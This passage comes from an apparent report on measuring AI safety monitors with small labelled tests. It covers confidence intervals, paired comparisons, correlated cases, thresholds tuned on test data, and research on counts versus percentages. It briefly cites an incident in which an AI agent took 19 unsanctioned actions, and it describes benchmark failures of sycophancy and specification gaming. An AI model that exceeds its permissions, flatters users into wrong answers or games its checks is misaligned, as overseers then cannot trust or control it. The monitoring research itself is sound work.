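| 2.6% | about 2,580 | 3.4% | 28 |
| 7.5% | about 7,490 | 1.2% | 79 |
| 19.9% | about 19,840 | 0.5% | 208 |

Such a test is little help to a manager deciding how many reviewers to hire, since the highest figure is more than seven times the lowest. But a company that needs half of its alarms to be real can reject A based on 40 clean cases, because at this base rate the vast majority of A's alarms will be false even at the low end of the interval.

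The detection rate is also uncertain, and A would raise an alarm for somewhere between 65 and 99 of the 100 failures. This uncertainty may matter more for the company's safety than the difference of 17,000 false alarms, even though it involves far fewer cases, because at the lower end A would miss 35 failures instead of 8.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many clean cases, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. If A had wrongly flagged 30 of 400 clean cases, the observed rate would still be 7.5%, and the Wilson interval would run from 5.3% to 10.5%. The company could then expect between about 5,300 and 10,500 false alarms, which is close enough for rough planning.

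### No false alarms at all

Suppose a detector flags none of the 40 clean cases. Its observed false-positive rate is 0%, but a detector that wrongly flags 1 clean case in 50 would also flag none of the 40 about 45% of the time.

The largest rate that still fits such a result is easy to find. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarm in *n* independent clean cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

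*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. With 40 clean cases, the rule gives 7.5% and the exact calculation gives 7.2%. D's true false-positive rate could therefore be almost the same as the rate A showed in the test, which would mean about 7,200 false alarms over the company's 100,000 runs.

The limit is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the possibility that the true rate is higher. The intervals in the earlier table put 2.5% on each side, which is why their upper ends for 0 of 40 are nearer 9%. A one-sided limit suits a claim such as "the false-positive rate is under 1%", because only a higher rate would make the claim false.

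To show a false-positive rate under 1%, testers need 299 clean cases with no false alarms, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 5%. If they decide beforehand to tolerate one false alarm, they need 473.

| Claim, at one-sided 95% confidence | Clean cases needed with no false alarm | Clean cases needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| under 5% | 59 | 93 |
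| under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good detector can easily fail such a test. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.5%, half the limit in the claim, would raise at least one false alarm in 299 clean cases about 78% of the time. A detector would need a true rate of about 1 in 2,800 to pass nine times out of ten.

Labelling time rises quickly as the claim gets stronger. At 27.5 minutes a transcript, the lower of the two estimates given earlier, one person would need about 137 hours to check 299 clean cases and about 1,370 hours to check 2,995. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's standard for his imaginary office, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 clean records without a false alarm.

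Few tests of AI monitors have nearly that many. The text classifier that Abbasi and colleagues trained did unusually well, flagging none of 825 clean runs, which puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 0.36%. At that limit, the company's runs would still produce about 360 false alarms for 100 real failures.

The rule also applies to missed failures. B missed none of 12 failures, and the exact one-sided upper limit on its miss rate is 22%. The same rule applies when reviewers audit a random sample of runs that a monitor passed and find nothing wrong.

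### How the intervals perform in simulations

Nobody knows the true rate in a real test, so researchers can't check whether an interval contains it. They check interval methods on simulated data instead. Bowyer and colleagues did this for small evaluations of language models, because many newer benchmarks are expensive to write and contain only tens or hundreds of items. They studied the share of questions a model gets right, which is a proportion, like a detection rate.

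They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They then computed intervals with each method and counted how many contained the true accuracy. They repeated the procedure five times with different random numbers, and the coverage figures barely changed.

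The normal interval's coverage was too low at every sample size. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results and measures how much the average varies, also did badly. It can't show any uncertainty in a perfect score, since every resample of 12 catches is another 12 catches. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both came close to their stated coverage, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

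Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate. They prefer Bayesian methods for more complicated quantities, such as F1, where a simple formula for the interval may not exist. They accept the normal interval for thousands of cases but don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the data. They advise using the better methods throughout, since these are just as easy to compute and perform no worse on large samples.

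But the simulation favored the Bayesian interval. It drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which is what the interval assumes, so the interval's average coverage was bound to be right. When the researchers drew accuracies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small samples and improved as the data grew. The uniform prior fits false-positive rates poorly because it treats a rate of 90% as being as plausible as 1%. For a detector with no false alarms in 40 clean cases, it gives an average estimate of 2.4%, or about 2,380 false alarms in the company's runs, so a forecast based on that estimate depends partly on the prior.

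An average over all accuracies also hides what happens near 0% and 100%, where useful detectors should be. Arawjo (2026) examined those regions more closely in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulating tests at twelve fixed rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. The Jeffreys interval in the table is another Bayesian interval, with a prior that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

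| 95% interval | Coverage with 15 cases | With 30 cases | With 100 cases | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 89.0% |

The normal interval does badly here because of tests with no events. At a true rate of 2%, about 74% of tests with 15 cases contain no events, and the interval then shrinks to zero width at 0% and misses the true rate. Coverage for Clopper-Pearson intervals never fell below 95% in any combination and averaged 97.6%, so they are a reasonable choice for someone who prefers an interval that is too wide to one that is occasionally too narrow.

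Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks. The normal interval did better there, but with 15 cases it still contained the true value only 84.9% of the time. He recommends the Wilson interval and advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 cases. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would report none for the 12 failures in the test of Detectors A and B. That cutoff is cautious for many kinds of data, since he recommends the Wilson interval for as few as 10 cases.

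*Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on how to score models that attempt each problem several times, also follows this advice. It uses Bayesian intervals with uniform priors and cites the findings of Bowyer and colleagues in support.

### Comparing two detectors

The Wilson intervals for the detection rates of A and B, 64.6% to 98.5% and 75.8% to 100%, mostly overlap. On the clean cases, A's interval is 2.6% to 19.9% and B's is 35.2% to 64.8%. The wide gap between them is good evidence of a real difference. An overlap is harder to interpret, because two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the detectors is well established. A significance test checks for a difference directly.

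A significance test is based on the assumption that both detectors have the same true rate. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Fisher's exact test works from the totals. A and B together gave 24 verdicts on failure cases, and 23 were catches. If the detectors are equally good, the single miss is as likely to be A's as B's. Either way, one detector has one more catch than the other, so the p-value is 1. The test gives no reason to think B is better at catching failures.

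The two detectors gave 80 verdicts on the clean cases, of which 23 were flags, 3 from A and 20 from B. If the flags had fallen on A and B at random, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 1 in 23,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. This small test can show that A produces fewer false positives because the difference is very large, but it can't show which detector catches more failures because the difference in detection is tiny.

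A test this small can show only a very large difference in detection. With 12 failure cases for each detector, Fisher's test finds a significant difference between a perfect score and a weaker one only if the weaker detector catches 7 or fewer. If A continued to miss 1 failure in 12 and B continued to miss none, the testers would need about 72 failure cases for each detector before the difference became significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes the general point that, in tests of language software, a small test set can reliably detect only large improvements.

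A p-value of 1 doesn't mean that A and B are equally good at detection. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, says that a non-significant difference at its sample size should be read as "no evidence of effect", which is a weaker claim than "no effect". A Bayesian analysis expresses this uncertainty more directly. Assuming uniform priors and independent results, there is a 76% probability that B's true detection rate is higher than A's. A buyer who cared only about detection could choose B on this mild evidence, but would have a 24% chance of picking the worse detector.

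### When both detectors saw the same cases

Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as if they came from separate samples, but A and B went through the same 52 cases. A better comparison checks whether the detectors agreed on each case. If both caught a failure or both missed it, the case doesn't help show which one is better, so McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If the detectors are equally good, either one is equally likely to be right in each disagreement.

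*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) includes a comparison of two ways of getting a language model to write database queries. On each of 40 questions, exactly one of the two methods was right. One method was right on 25 of these and the other on 15. A fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the p-value is 0.15 and the lead could easily be luck.

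A and B disagree on only one of the failure cases, which B caught and A missed. The p-value is again 1. It would be 0.03 with six disagreements all in B's favor, and 0.06 with five. Since A missed only one failure, no detector could do significantly better than A on these 12 cases.

Comparing the detectors on the clean cases requires knowing which cases each one flagged, and the two-by-two tables don't show this. If B flagged all 3 of the cases A flagged, they disagreed on 17 cases and A was right on every one, for a p-value of about 0.00002. If B flagged none of those 3, they disagreed on 23 cases and A was right on 20, for a p-value of about 0.0005. The conclusion is the same either way, but it might not be if the false-positive counts were closer, and readers would then need each detector's verdict on each case to find out.

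Testing both detectors on the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed, because hard cases tend to be hard for both and this shared difficulty cancels out. In 40 comparisons of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that an analysis ignoring the pairing typically needed 2.15 times as many test items as McNemar's test. Even so, *Judging the Judges* estimates that its McNemar tests, on 400 items each, needed roughly 40 to 50 disagreements to have a good chance of detecting an effect.

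Both exact tests are conservative with small counts. The mid-p version of McNemar's test, a common adjustment, counts only half the probability of the observed split. Five disagreements that all go one way then give a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.06. In Arawjo's simulations, this version detected real differences 33% of the time, compared with 28% for the unadjusted test, and it still reported differences where none existed less than 5% of the time, the conventional limit. He recommends it for yes-or-no results.

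To estimate the size of the difference, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo compared this with an older formula by Bonett and Price. In the worst setting he tried, the formula's interval contained the true difference 91.7% of the time and the Bayesian interval 89.0%. The formula also runs much faster, but either would work for a test like the one of A and B.

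### Related cases

These calculations assume the cases are independent, but in tests of AI agents they often aren't. The 12 failure cases might consist of three runs on each of four tasks. If a detector detects the failure in one run on a task, it will probably detect it in the other two, so the second and third runs add less information than the first. Synthetic failure transcripts can have the same problem when one language model writes all of them from a few templates.

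Statisticians allow for correlation between cases in the same group by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With three runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, A's 12 failure cases count as 6 independent ones. The lower end of the Wilson interval for A's detection rate then falls from 65% to about 52%.

The effect can be worse when the detector raises no false alarms. Suppose the 40 clean cases are four runs on each of ten tasks, and the detector always gives the same result for all four runs on a task. The testers have then effectively seen only ten clean cases, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 26% instead of 7.2%.

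Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the AISI incident belonged together, which shows how strong the connection between cases can be in practice. If a monitor had flagged all 19, a Wilson interval calculated as if they were independent would put its detection rate above 83%, even though the evidence would amount to little more than one success.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests made up of groups of related questions. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value too rarely. A standard correction widens the normal interval according to how similar the results within each group are, but its coverage was also too low on small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate reached the right coverage, although it again had the advantage of matching the process that generated the data. Researchers can also resample whole problems instead of single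 runs, but this is reliable only with a fair number of problems. None of these methods can help if the testers don't record which cases belong together.

### A threshold chosen on the test cases

The binomial model also assumes that the detector was fixed before the test began. A's makers may have looked at all 52 scores and then picked the threshold that gave 11 detections out of 12 and 3 false positives out of 40. If so, the threshold fits chance features of these cases, and A will probably do worse on new ones.

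How much this matters depends on how they picked the threshold. If they put it just above the highest score of any clean case, any detector would get 0 false positives out of 40. On new runs of the same kind, the false-positive rate would average 1 in 41, or 2.4%. The one-sided limit of 7.2% would still hold. The interval for the detection rate would also hold, because the failure cases had no influence on the threshold. The same is true of METR's approach, which fixes the share of clean runs flagged at 5% and then measures detection.

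The intervals are not valid when testers choose the threshold that gives the best results on the same failures and clean cases. Suppose a detector's scores are random. With 12 failures and 40 clean cases, the best-looking threshold would still put its detection rate nearly 20 percentage points above its false-positive rate on average, by a rough calculation. The Wilson formula uses only the final counts, so it can't account for the search.

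Rewording a language model's instructions until it does well on the test cases causes the same problem. Arawjo observes that tools for building language-model judges rarely separate the examples used to adjust a judge from those used to check it, though doing so is routine elsewhere in machine learning.

The remedy is to choose the threshold and the wording on one set of cases and count the errors on another. But splitting 12 failure cases in half leaves only 6 for the final count, and detecting all 6 shows only that the detection rate is above about 61%, at one-sided 95% confidence. This is probably part of why researchers are tempted to use the same cases for both steps.

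### The best of many versions

Developers usually try several prompts, models and settings before they publish a detector. Suppose they try ten versions, each with a true detection rate of 80%. Each version has about a 7% chance of catching all 12 failures. If the versions make their errors independently, the chance that at least one of them catches all 12 is about 51%.

The same selection undermines a record of no false alarms. Suppose all ten versions have a true false-positive rate of 7.5%. A single version would have a 4.4% chance of producing no false alarms on 40 clean cases. The rule-of-three calculation would then wrongly put its rate below 7.2%, but 95% confidence allows such errors in up to 5% of tests. If the versions' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten would produce no false alarms is 36%. A developer who published only that version would therefore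 make a false claim far more often than the stated confidence suggests. Versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance would lie between 4.4% and 36%.

Testers can correct for the number of attempts by demanding stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of versions, so each of ten versions gets 0.5%. The upper limit for 0 of 40 then rises from 7.2% to 12.4%, and showing that a rate is under 1% takes 528 clean cases instead of 299. Arawjo recommends the closely related Šidák correction for sets of intervals from small samples, which gives almost the same limit here.

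Readers can apply either correction themselves, but only if the developers say how many versions they tried. No correction is needed if the developers test the winning version alone on fresh cases.

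## How readers understand counts and percentages

The makers of Detector A could write that it "detects 92% of failures", or that it caught 11 of 12 failure cases and flagged 3 of 40 clean cases. The second version is a few words longer, but it lets readers do several calculations that the first does not.

### What readers can work out from counts

A detection rate of 92% could come from 11 of 12 failure cases, 23 of 25, or 1,100 of 1,200. The Wilson interval runs from 65% to 99% with 12 cases and from 90% to 93% with 1,200. Readers who see only the percentage cannot tell which of these tests produced it.

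With 12 failure cases, each case changes the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. A detector that catches 10 scores 83%, one that catches 11 scores 92%, and no score in between is possible. Adding a decimal place makes the percentage more misleading, because readers who see "91.7%" may think the test could pick up differences of a tenth of a point.

Readers can also recalculate the results if they disagree with a label. If a reader decides that the one run A missed was actually clean, A's detection rate becomes 11 of 11 and its false-positive count becomes 3 of 41. If the mislabelled run was instead one that A caught, the results become 10 of 11 and 4 of 41, so the false-positive rate rises from 7.5% to 9.8%.

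Counts from different tests can be added, but only if the tests used similar kinds of clean case. If a second team ran A at the same threshold on 160 other clean cases and A flagged 6, the total would be 9 of 200, or 4.5%, with a Wilson interval of 2.4% to 8.3%. The company with 100,000 runs could then expect between about 2,400 and 8,300 false alarms, a much narrower range than the 40 cases gave. Someone who had only the two percentages, 7.5% and 3.75%, might average them and get 5.6%, which gives the 40 cases as much weight as the 160.

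### Experiments with natural frequencies

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people reason better about tests when they see counts rather than percentages. Participants usually have to work out a test's precision from the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate, as in the calculation for A and B.

The best-known problem is about breast cancer screening. In its percentage version, a woman of 40 who attends screening has a 1% chance of having the disease. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites earlier research in which 95 of 100 physicians put this chance between 70% and 80%.

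The same problem is easier when stated in counts. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So only 8 of the 103 positive tests are correct. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. A doctor would get them by tallying patients as they came in, without deciding beforehand how many sick and healthy people to include.

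Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student saw every problem in two versions, a week apart. The researchers accepted an answer only if the number was exactly right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems when the figures were given as percentages and 46% when they were given as counts. In a shorter version, which gave only the total of positive tests and the number of those that were correct, they solved 28% with percentages and 50% with counts.

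Some students gave the detection rate itself as the answer, in 67 of 433 answers (15%) to the standard percentage version and 36 of 445 (8%) to the matching version in counts. Someone who made the same mistake with Detector A would take "detects 92% of failures" to mean that 92% of its alarms are real.

Experts make similar mistakes. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998) reports a study in which 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf worked on problems about four diagnostic tests. The physicians had practised for 14 years on average (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999, *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*). On the breast cancer problem, 8% of those who saw probabilities came close to the right answer, compared with 46% of those who saw counts. Counts also helped with the other three problems.

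The 1999 paper also describes an AIDS counsellor advising a man at low risk of HIV. The counsellor said that about 0.1% of such men had the virus and that the test was right 99.9% of the time for both infected and uninfected men. When the man asked how likely he was to have HIV if he tested positive, the counsellor said 99.9%. The mistake is easy to see in counts. Of 1,000 such men, one has the virus and tests positive, and about one of the other 999 also tests positive, so the chance is about 1 in 2.

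In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students attempted four tasks, some of which involved several tests at once. They got 7% right with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. The gap was widest on the simplest task, where 1% of answers were right with probabilities and 59% with natural frequencies.

Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies of doctors and other health workers. All five studies that compared natural frequencies with probabilities found better estimates with natural frequencies. The reviewers did not formally assess bias in the studies, because no accepted tool existed for this kind of research. One randomised trial also tested pictures. Participants got 23% right with probabilities alone, 48% with natural frequencies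 alone, 68% with probabilities and pictures, and 73% with natural frequencies and pictures. In that trial, adding pictures to probabilities helped more than switching to natural frequencies.

Whiting and colleagues also found that people may know a definition without being able to use it. In four studies, between 76% and 88% of doctors picked out the correct definition of sensitivity, the medical term for the detection rate. But in the 13 studies that reported the share of participants who correctly worked out the chance of disease, that share ranged from 0% to 61%. In one study, 56% of participants thought a negative test made disease more likely. Likelihood ratios don't reliably help. Only 17% of health workers in one study could define them, and studies comparing them with sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) had mixed results.

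The largest body of evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented an early version covering 30 papers and 90 comparisons. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that the published 2017 version found an average of 4% correct answers with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. This is a sixfold improvement, but about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong.

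| Readers and task | Correct with probabilities | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 students, 15 problems (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage) | 16% | 46% |
| The same students, shorter version | 28% | 50% |
| 48 physicians, breast cancer problem (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage) | 8% | 46% |
| One randomised trial, without pictures (Whiting and colleagues) | 23% | 48% |
| Average in the 2017 meta-analysis (Weber and colleagues) | 4% | 24% |

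### Why many readers still get it wrong

To find the reason, Weber and colleagues asked 180 university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, to write down their calculations. When a problem gave counts, 49% of the students converted them to probabilities before starting. Only 9% of the students who converted the counts got the right answer, compared with 61% of those who kept them. The researchers suggest that years of school exercises had made probabilities seem like the proper way to do statistics.

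The students chose their own method, so ability could explain part of the gap, but the group with the strongest mathematical training was no more likely than the others to calculate with counts. The benefit also depended heavily on the problem. The success rate rose from 22% with probabilities to 51% with counts in a question about heroin addiction, but only from 19% to 22% in one about drunk drivers.

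Even simple arithmetic deters some readers. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes research in which success dropped sharply once a problem needed more than one calculation. In a survey of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that natural frequencies mainly helped those already good with numbers. Authors who want readers to know a detector's precision should therefore probably state it, even if readers could calculate it from the counts.

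Training can improve answers more than changing the format alone. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved the breast cancer problem from probabilities, and 87% did so after learning to translate them into natural frequencies. Bayes' formula can also be taught, though people may forget it sooner. In an experiment described by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, about 60% of answers were right after training in the formula and 75% to 90% after training in natural frequencies. Five weeks later, the formula group fell to about 20%, while the natural-frequency group held steady. When the researchers offered a reward, the formula group stayed at about 70%, partly because some participants had reviewed what they learned.

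### Why counts help

Psychologists agree that natural frequencies help but disagree about why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people evolved to learn from events they could count, long before percentages existed. They also point out that the arithmetic is simpler, because natural frequencies already include the base rate. Supporters of the rival "nested sets" account think counts help by showing which groups are contained in others, such as the women with cancer among all the women who test positive. On this account, any format that shows the groups clearly should help, including percentages.

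Lewis and Keren, who support a version of this second view, proposed in 1999 that the benefit came from statements that combine two facts, such as "8 women have cancer and test positive". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their own experiment had already included percentages that combined the facts. Success was 16% with ordinary percentages, 28% with the combined percentages, and 50% with the matching counts. Combining the facts therefore seems to explain some of the benefit, but it doesn't explain all of it.

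Mellers and McGraw raised a different objection, that counts help much less when the disease or other event is common. Their own experiment showed this at a base rate of 15%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage checked their 15 original problems and found the same loss of benefit on the problem with that base rate, which concerned a taxi accident, but not on three others with base rates of 30%, 36% and 80%. This dispute matters little for AI monitors in a setting like the company's, where only 1 run in 1,000 contains a failure.

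More recent evidence gives the nested-sets account some support. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study that trained two groups with diagrams, one using counts and the other using statements about chances. Both groups improved to between 64% and 74% correct, and the analysis favoured no effect of wording. In another study, advanced medical students read diagrams that already contained all the numbers they needed. They solved 70% to 73% of the problems presented in probabilities and 80% of those presented in counts. These students may have been unusually well prepared, and reading a number from a diagram is easier than calculating it.

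Fenwick and colleagues treat the two accounts as complementary and suggest that skilled people have several methods to choose from. Both accounts give someone reporting on a detector a reason to show how the alarms divide into real and false ones. They differ more on whether a clear diagram with percentages would work as well as one with counts.

### Why a detector's test counts are different

"11 of 12" and "3 of 40" are not natural frequencies, though they look like them, because the testers decided how many failure cases and clean cases to include. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage illustrate this distinction in their 1999 paper with an imaginary study of 1,000 women with breast cancer and 1,000 without. The test is positive for 800 women in the first group and 100 in the second. In this study, 800 of the 900 positive tests (89%) are correct, but among women who attend screening the figure is about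 7.5%.

The same shortcut gives 79% for Detector A, far above its precision at the company. Readers may even be more likely to make this mistake when they see counts, because adding the real and false alarms is the right method with natural frequencies.

Lewis and Keren found that people solved fewer problems with counts from groups of fixed size than with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage agreed and said that such counts were no easier to use than percentages. The large improvements in the experiments above are therefore not evidence that reporting "11 of 12 and 3 of 40" helps readers judge how many alarms will be real.

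To get that benefit, authors have to convert the results into natural frequencies for a particular setting. For example, the earlier projection for the company's 100,000 runs was about 92 real alarms and 7,490 false ones.

When the result is given as 7,490 false alarms in 100,000 runs, a reader could easily mistake 100,000 for the size of the test. Nobody ran the detector that many times. Weber and colleagues distinguish observed frequencies from expected ones, and the 7,490 false alarms are only expected. Anyone reporting that number would also need to say that the estimate comes from 40 clean cases and give its range.

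Lewis and Keren argued for percentages on the grounds that readers can apply the same detection rate and false-positive rate to any group once they know its base rate. The earlier tables used this method to project A's precision at four base rates. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the rates often change with the base rate. For example, mammography misses more cancers in younger women, who are also less likely to have the disease. AI monitors have a similar problem. Abbasi and colleagues' classifier flagged difficult clean runs far more often than ordinary ones. Switching between counts and percentages does not correct for this.

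### When counts mislead

People sometimes focus on the first number in a count and give too little attention to the second. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. In a 1994 study by Denes-Raj and Epstein, participants won money if they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. They could choose a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a large one with, for example, 9 in 100. Many chose the large bowl, and some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

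A report on detectors could mislead readers in the same way. A detector that flags 20 of 1,000 clean cases has a lower false-positive rate (2%) than detector A, which flagged 3 of 40 (7.5%), but it may look worse because 20 is more than 3. Even careful readers will struggle to compare 11 of 12 with 37 of 41 without doing the division, which gives 92% and 90%.

Readers do better with percentages on some tasks. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* studied questions about how often two things happen together, such as the chance that a woman has breast cancer and also tests positive. Fenwick and colleagues report that percentages produced more correct answers than counts in three of five ways of presenting the information, including two-by-two tables. A similar question for a monitor is what share of all runs contain a failure that the monitor misses. For Detector A at the company,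 that share is about 8 in 100,000, and a reader could read it directly from a table of percentages.

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, cites a review that found health workers and patients understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, and an article from the same year that called natural frequencies a poor choice for explaining the benefits and harms of treatment. He attributes this apparent contradiction to different definitions of "natural frequencies". On his account, both findings can be right, and neither justifies a general rule that counts are clearer.

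### Giving counts, percentages and intervals together

For a small test, the evidence supports reporting counts and percentages together, with an interval. For example, a report could say that detector A caught 11 of 12 failure cases (92%, 95% interval 65% to 99%) and flagged 3 of 40 clean cases (7.5%, 95% interval 3% to 20%). The percentages make detectors easier to compare, the counts let readers check the calculation, and the intervals save them from calculating the uncertainty.

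Counts are worth including in small tests mainly because they can show the sample size and so make it possible to calculate intervals, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage pointed out in 1995. Their experiment tested only whether students could find a single best estimate, so it can't show whether someone who reads "11 of 12" will be more cautious than someone who reads "92%". Printing the interval is a sensible precaution, though readers could overlook that too.

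The participants in these experiments were mostly students and health workers, and many of the problems were medical. It seems reasonable to infer that the results also apply to people who read evaluations of AI monitors, because the calculation is the same. But engineers may be more comfortable with numbers than the average participant, so they could need less help from counts or, if Chapman and Liu's result carries over, benefit more from them.

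Under STARD 2015, a reporting standard for studies of medical diagnostic tests, papers should include a table comparing the test's results with the correct diagnoses, and estimates of accuracy with their precision, such as 95% intervals. A 2025 extension for artificial intelligence, STARD-AI, adds items on the data and on how researchers evaluated the AI system.

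## What labelled tests of AI monitors report

In a labelled test, the researchers know which cases contain a failure, so they can fill in all four counts of the two-by-two table. Papers on AI monitors usually give rates, averages or a single score instead. The design of the test determines how much of the table readers can reconstruct from those figures.

### Failure and clean versions of the same task

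AutoMonitor-Bench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, pairs each of its 1,505 failures with a clean response to the same task, for a total of 3,010 cases. Without this pairing, a monitor could score well without detecting failures. For example, if all the failures were long programs and all the clean cases were short chats, a monitor could get a perfect score just by telling code from conversation.

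The researchers built the pairs differently for each kind of failure. The 1,172 cases on safety violations include harmful and harmless answers to the same harmful request, and insecure and secure versions of the same program. For the 962 cases on sycophancy and bias, they added a misleading hint to a question, such as a user's claim to be certain of a wrong answer. They kept the question only if a model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. For the other 876 cases, on specification gaming, they added a temptation, such as a bonus for finishing today or a remark that the system relies on the model's own report of whether the tests passed.

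They then ran 22 language models as monitors and reported a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each. The simplest prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict. A second prompt also asked for quoted evidence, and a third, which they tried as a follow-up, included a few labelled examples. Four of the monitors did as follows, with the share of failures missed first and the share of clean cases flagged second:

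| Monitor | Verdict only | With quoted evidence | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest miss rate in the table, 7%, when it has to quote evidence. Its 93% detection rate is about the same as Detector A's, but it flags 58% of the clean cases, compared with 7.5% for A, so reporting only the detection rate would hide a large difference between them. Gemini's likelihood ratio falls from about 2.4 with the plain prompt to 1.6 with the evidence prompt, which means it catches more failures but each alarm is weaker evidence of one. Qwen3-14B improved on both rates when it had to quote evidence, so a prompt's effect on one monitor is a poor guide to its effect on another.

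Because the paper gives both rates and the number of cases, a reader can rebuild the table for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the evidence prompt:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cases | about 1,400 | about 105 | 1,505 |
| Clean cases | about 873 | about 632 | 1,505 |

Rounding to whole percentages leaves each count uncertain by about 8 cases. For GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt, weighting the miss rates in the three categories by category size gives an overall miss rate of 34%, but the paper reports 36%. The difference is about 36 cases, which is too large to come from rounding. The reported rate may be an average over smaller groups of tasks, or some verdicts may be missing.

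The rates also don't show exactly how often a monitor judged both versions of a task correctly, which would require the verdicts for each pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the failures and passed 42% of the clean versions, so it judged both correctly in between 35% (93 + 42 − 100) and 42% of the pairs.

With this many cases, the margin of sampling error around the 58% is small, about 2.5 points either way if the cases are independent. They probably aren't, because the researchers reused a limited set of hints and temptations, so the margin is probably somewhat wider.

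### Errors that nobody planted

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests monitors on mistakes that models made themselves rather than on constructed failures, because an inserted flaw may not resemble a real one. Its researchers had three AI models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and write out their working in numbered steps. Eight other language model runs then acted as monitors and checked the resulting 237 solutions for errors. One of the eight used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written a third of the solutions.

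Natural errors are harder to label than planted ones. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models separately debated all 237. Where both the physicists and the models had judged a solution, they agreed on whether it contained an error 79.3% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, so for about one in five of these solutions, the "known" answer was one person's choice between two conflicting opinions.

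The paper gives detection rates and the share of clean solutions passed to three decimal places, and that is enough to recover the counts. Its text describes 107 solutions with an error and 130 without. The rates fit only 108 and 129, so one label probably changed between two versions of the analysis. These are the results when the monitors had no answer key:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Clean solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
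|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 105 of 108 | 119 of 129 | 0.525 |
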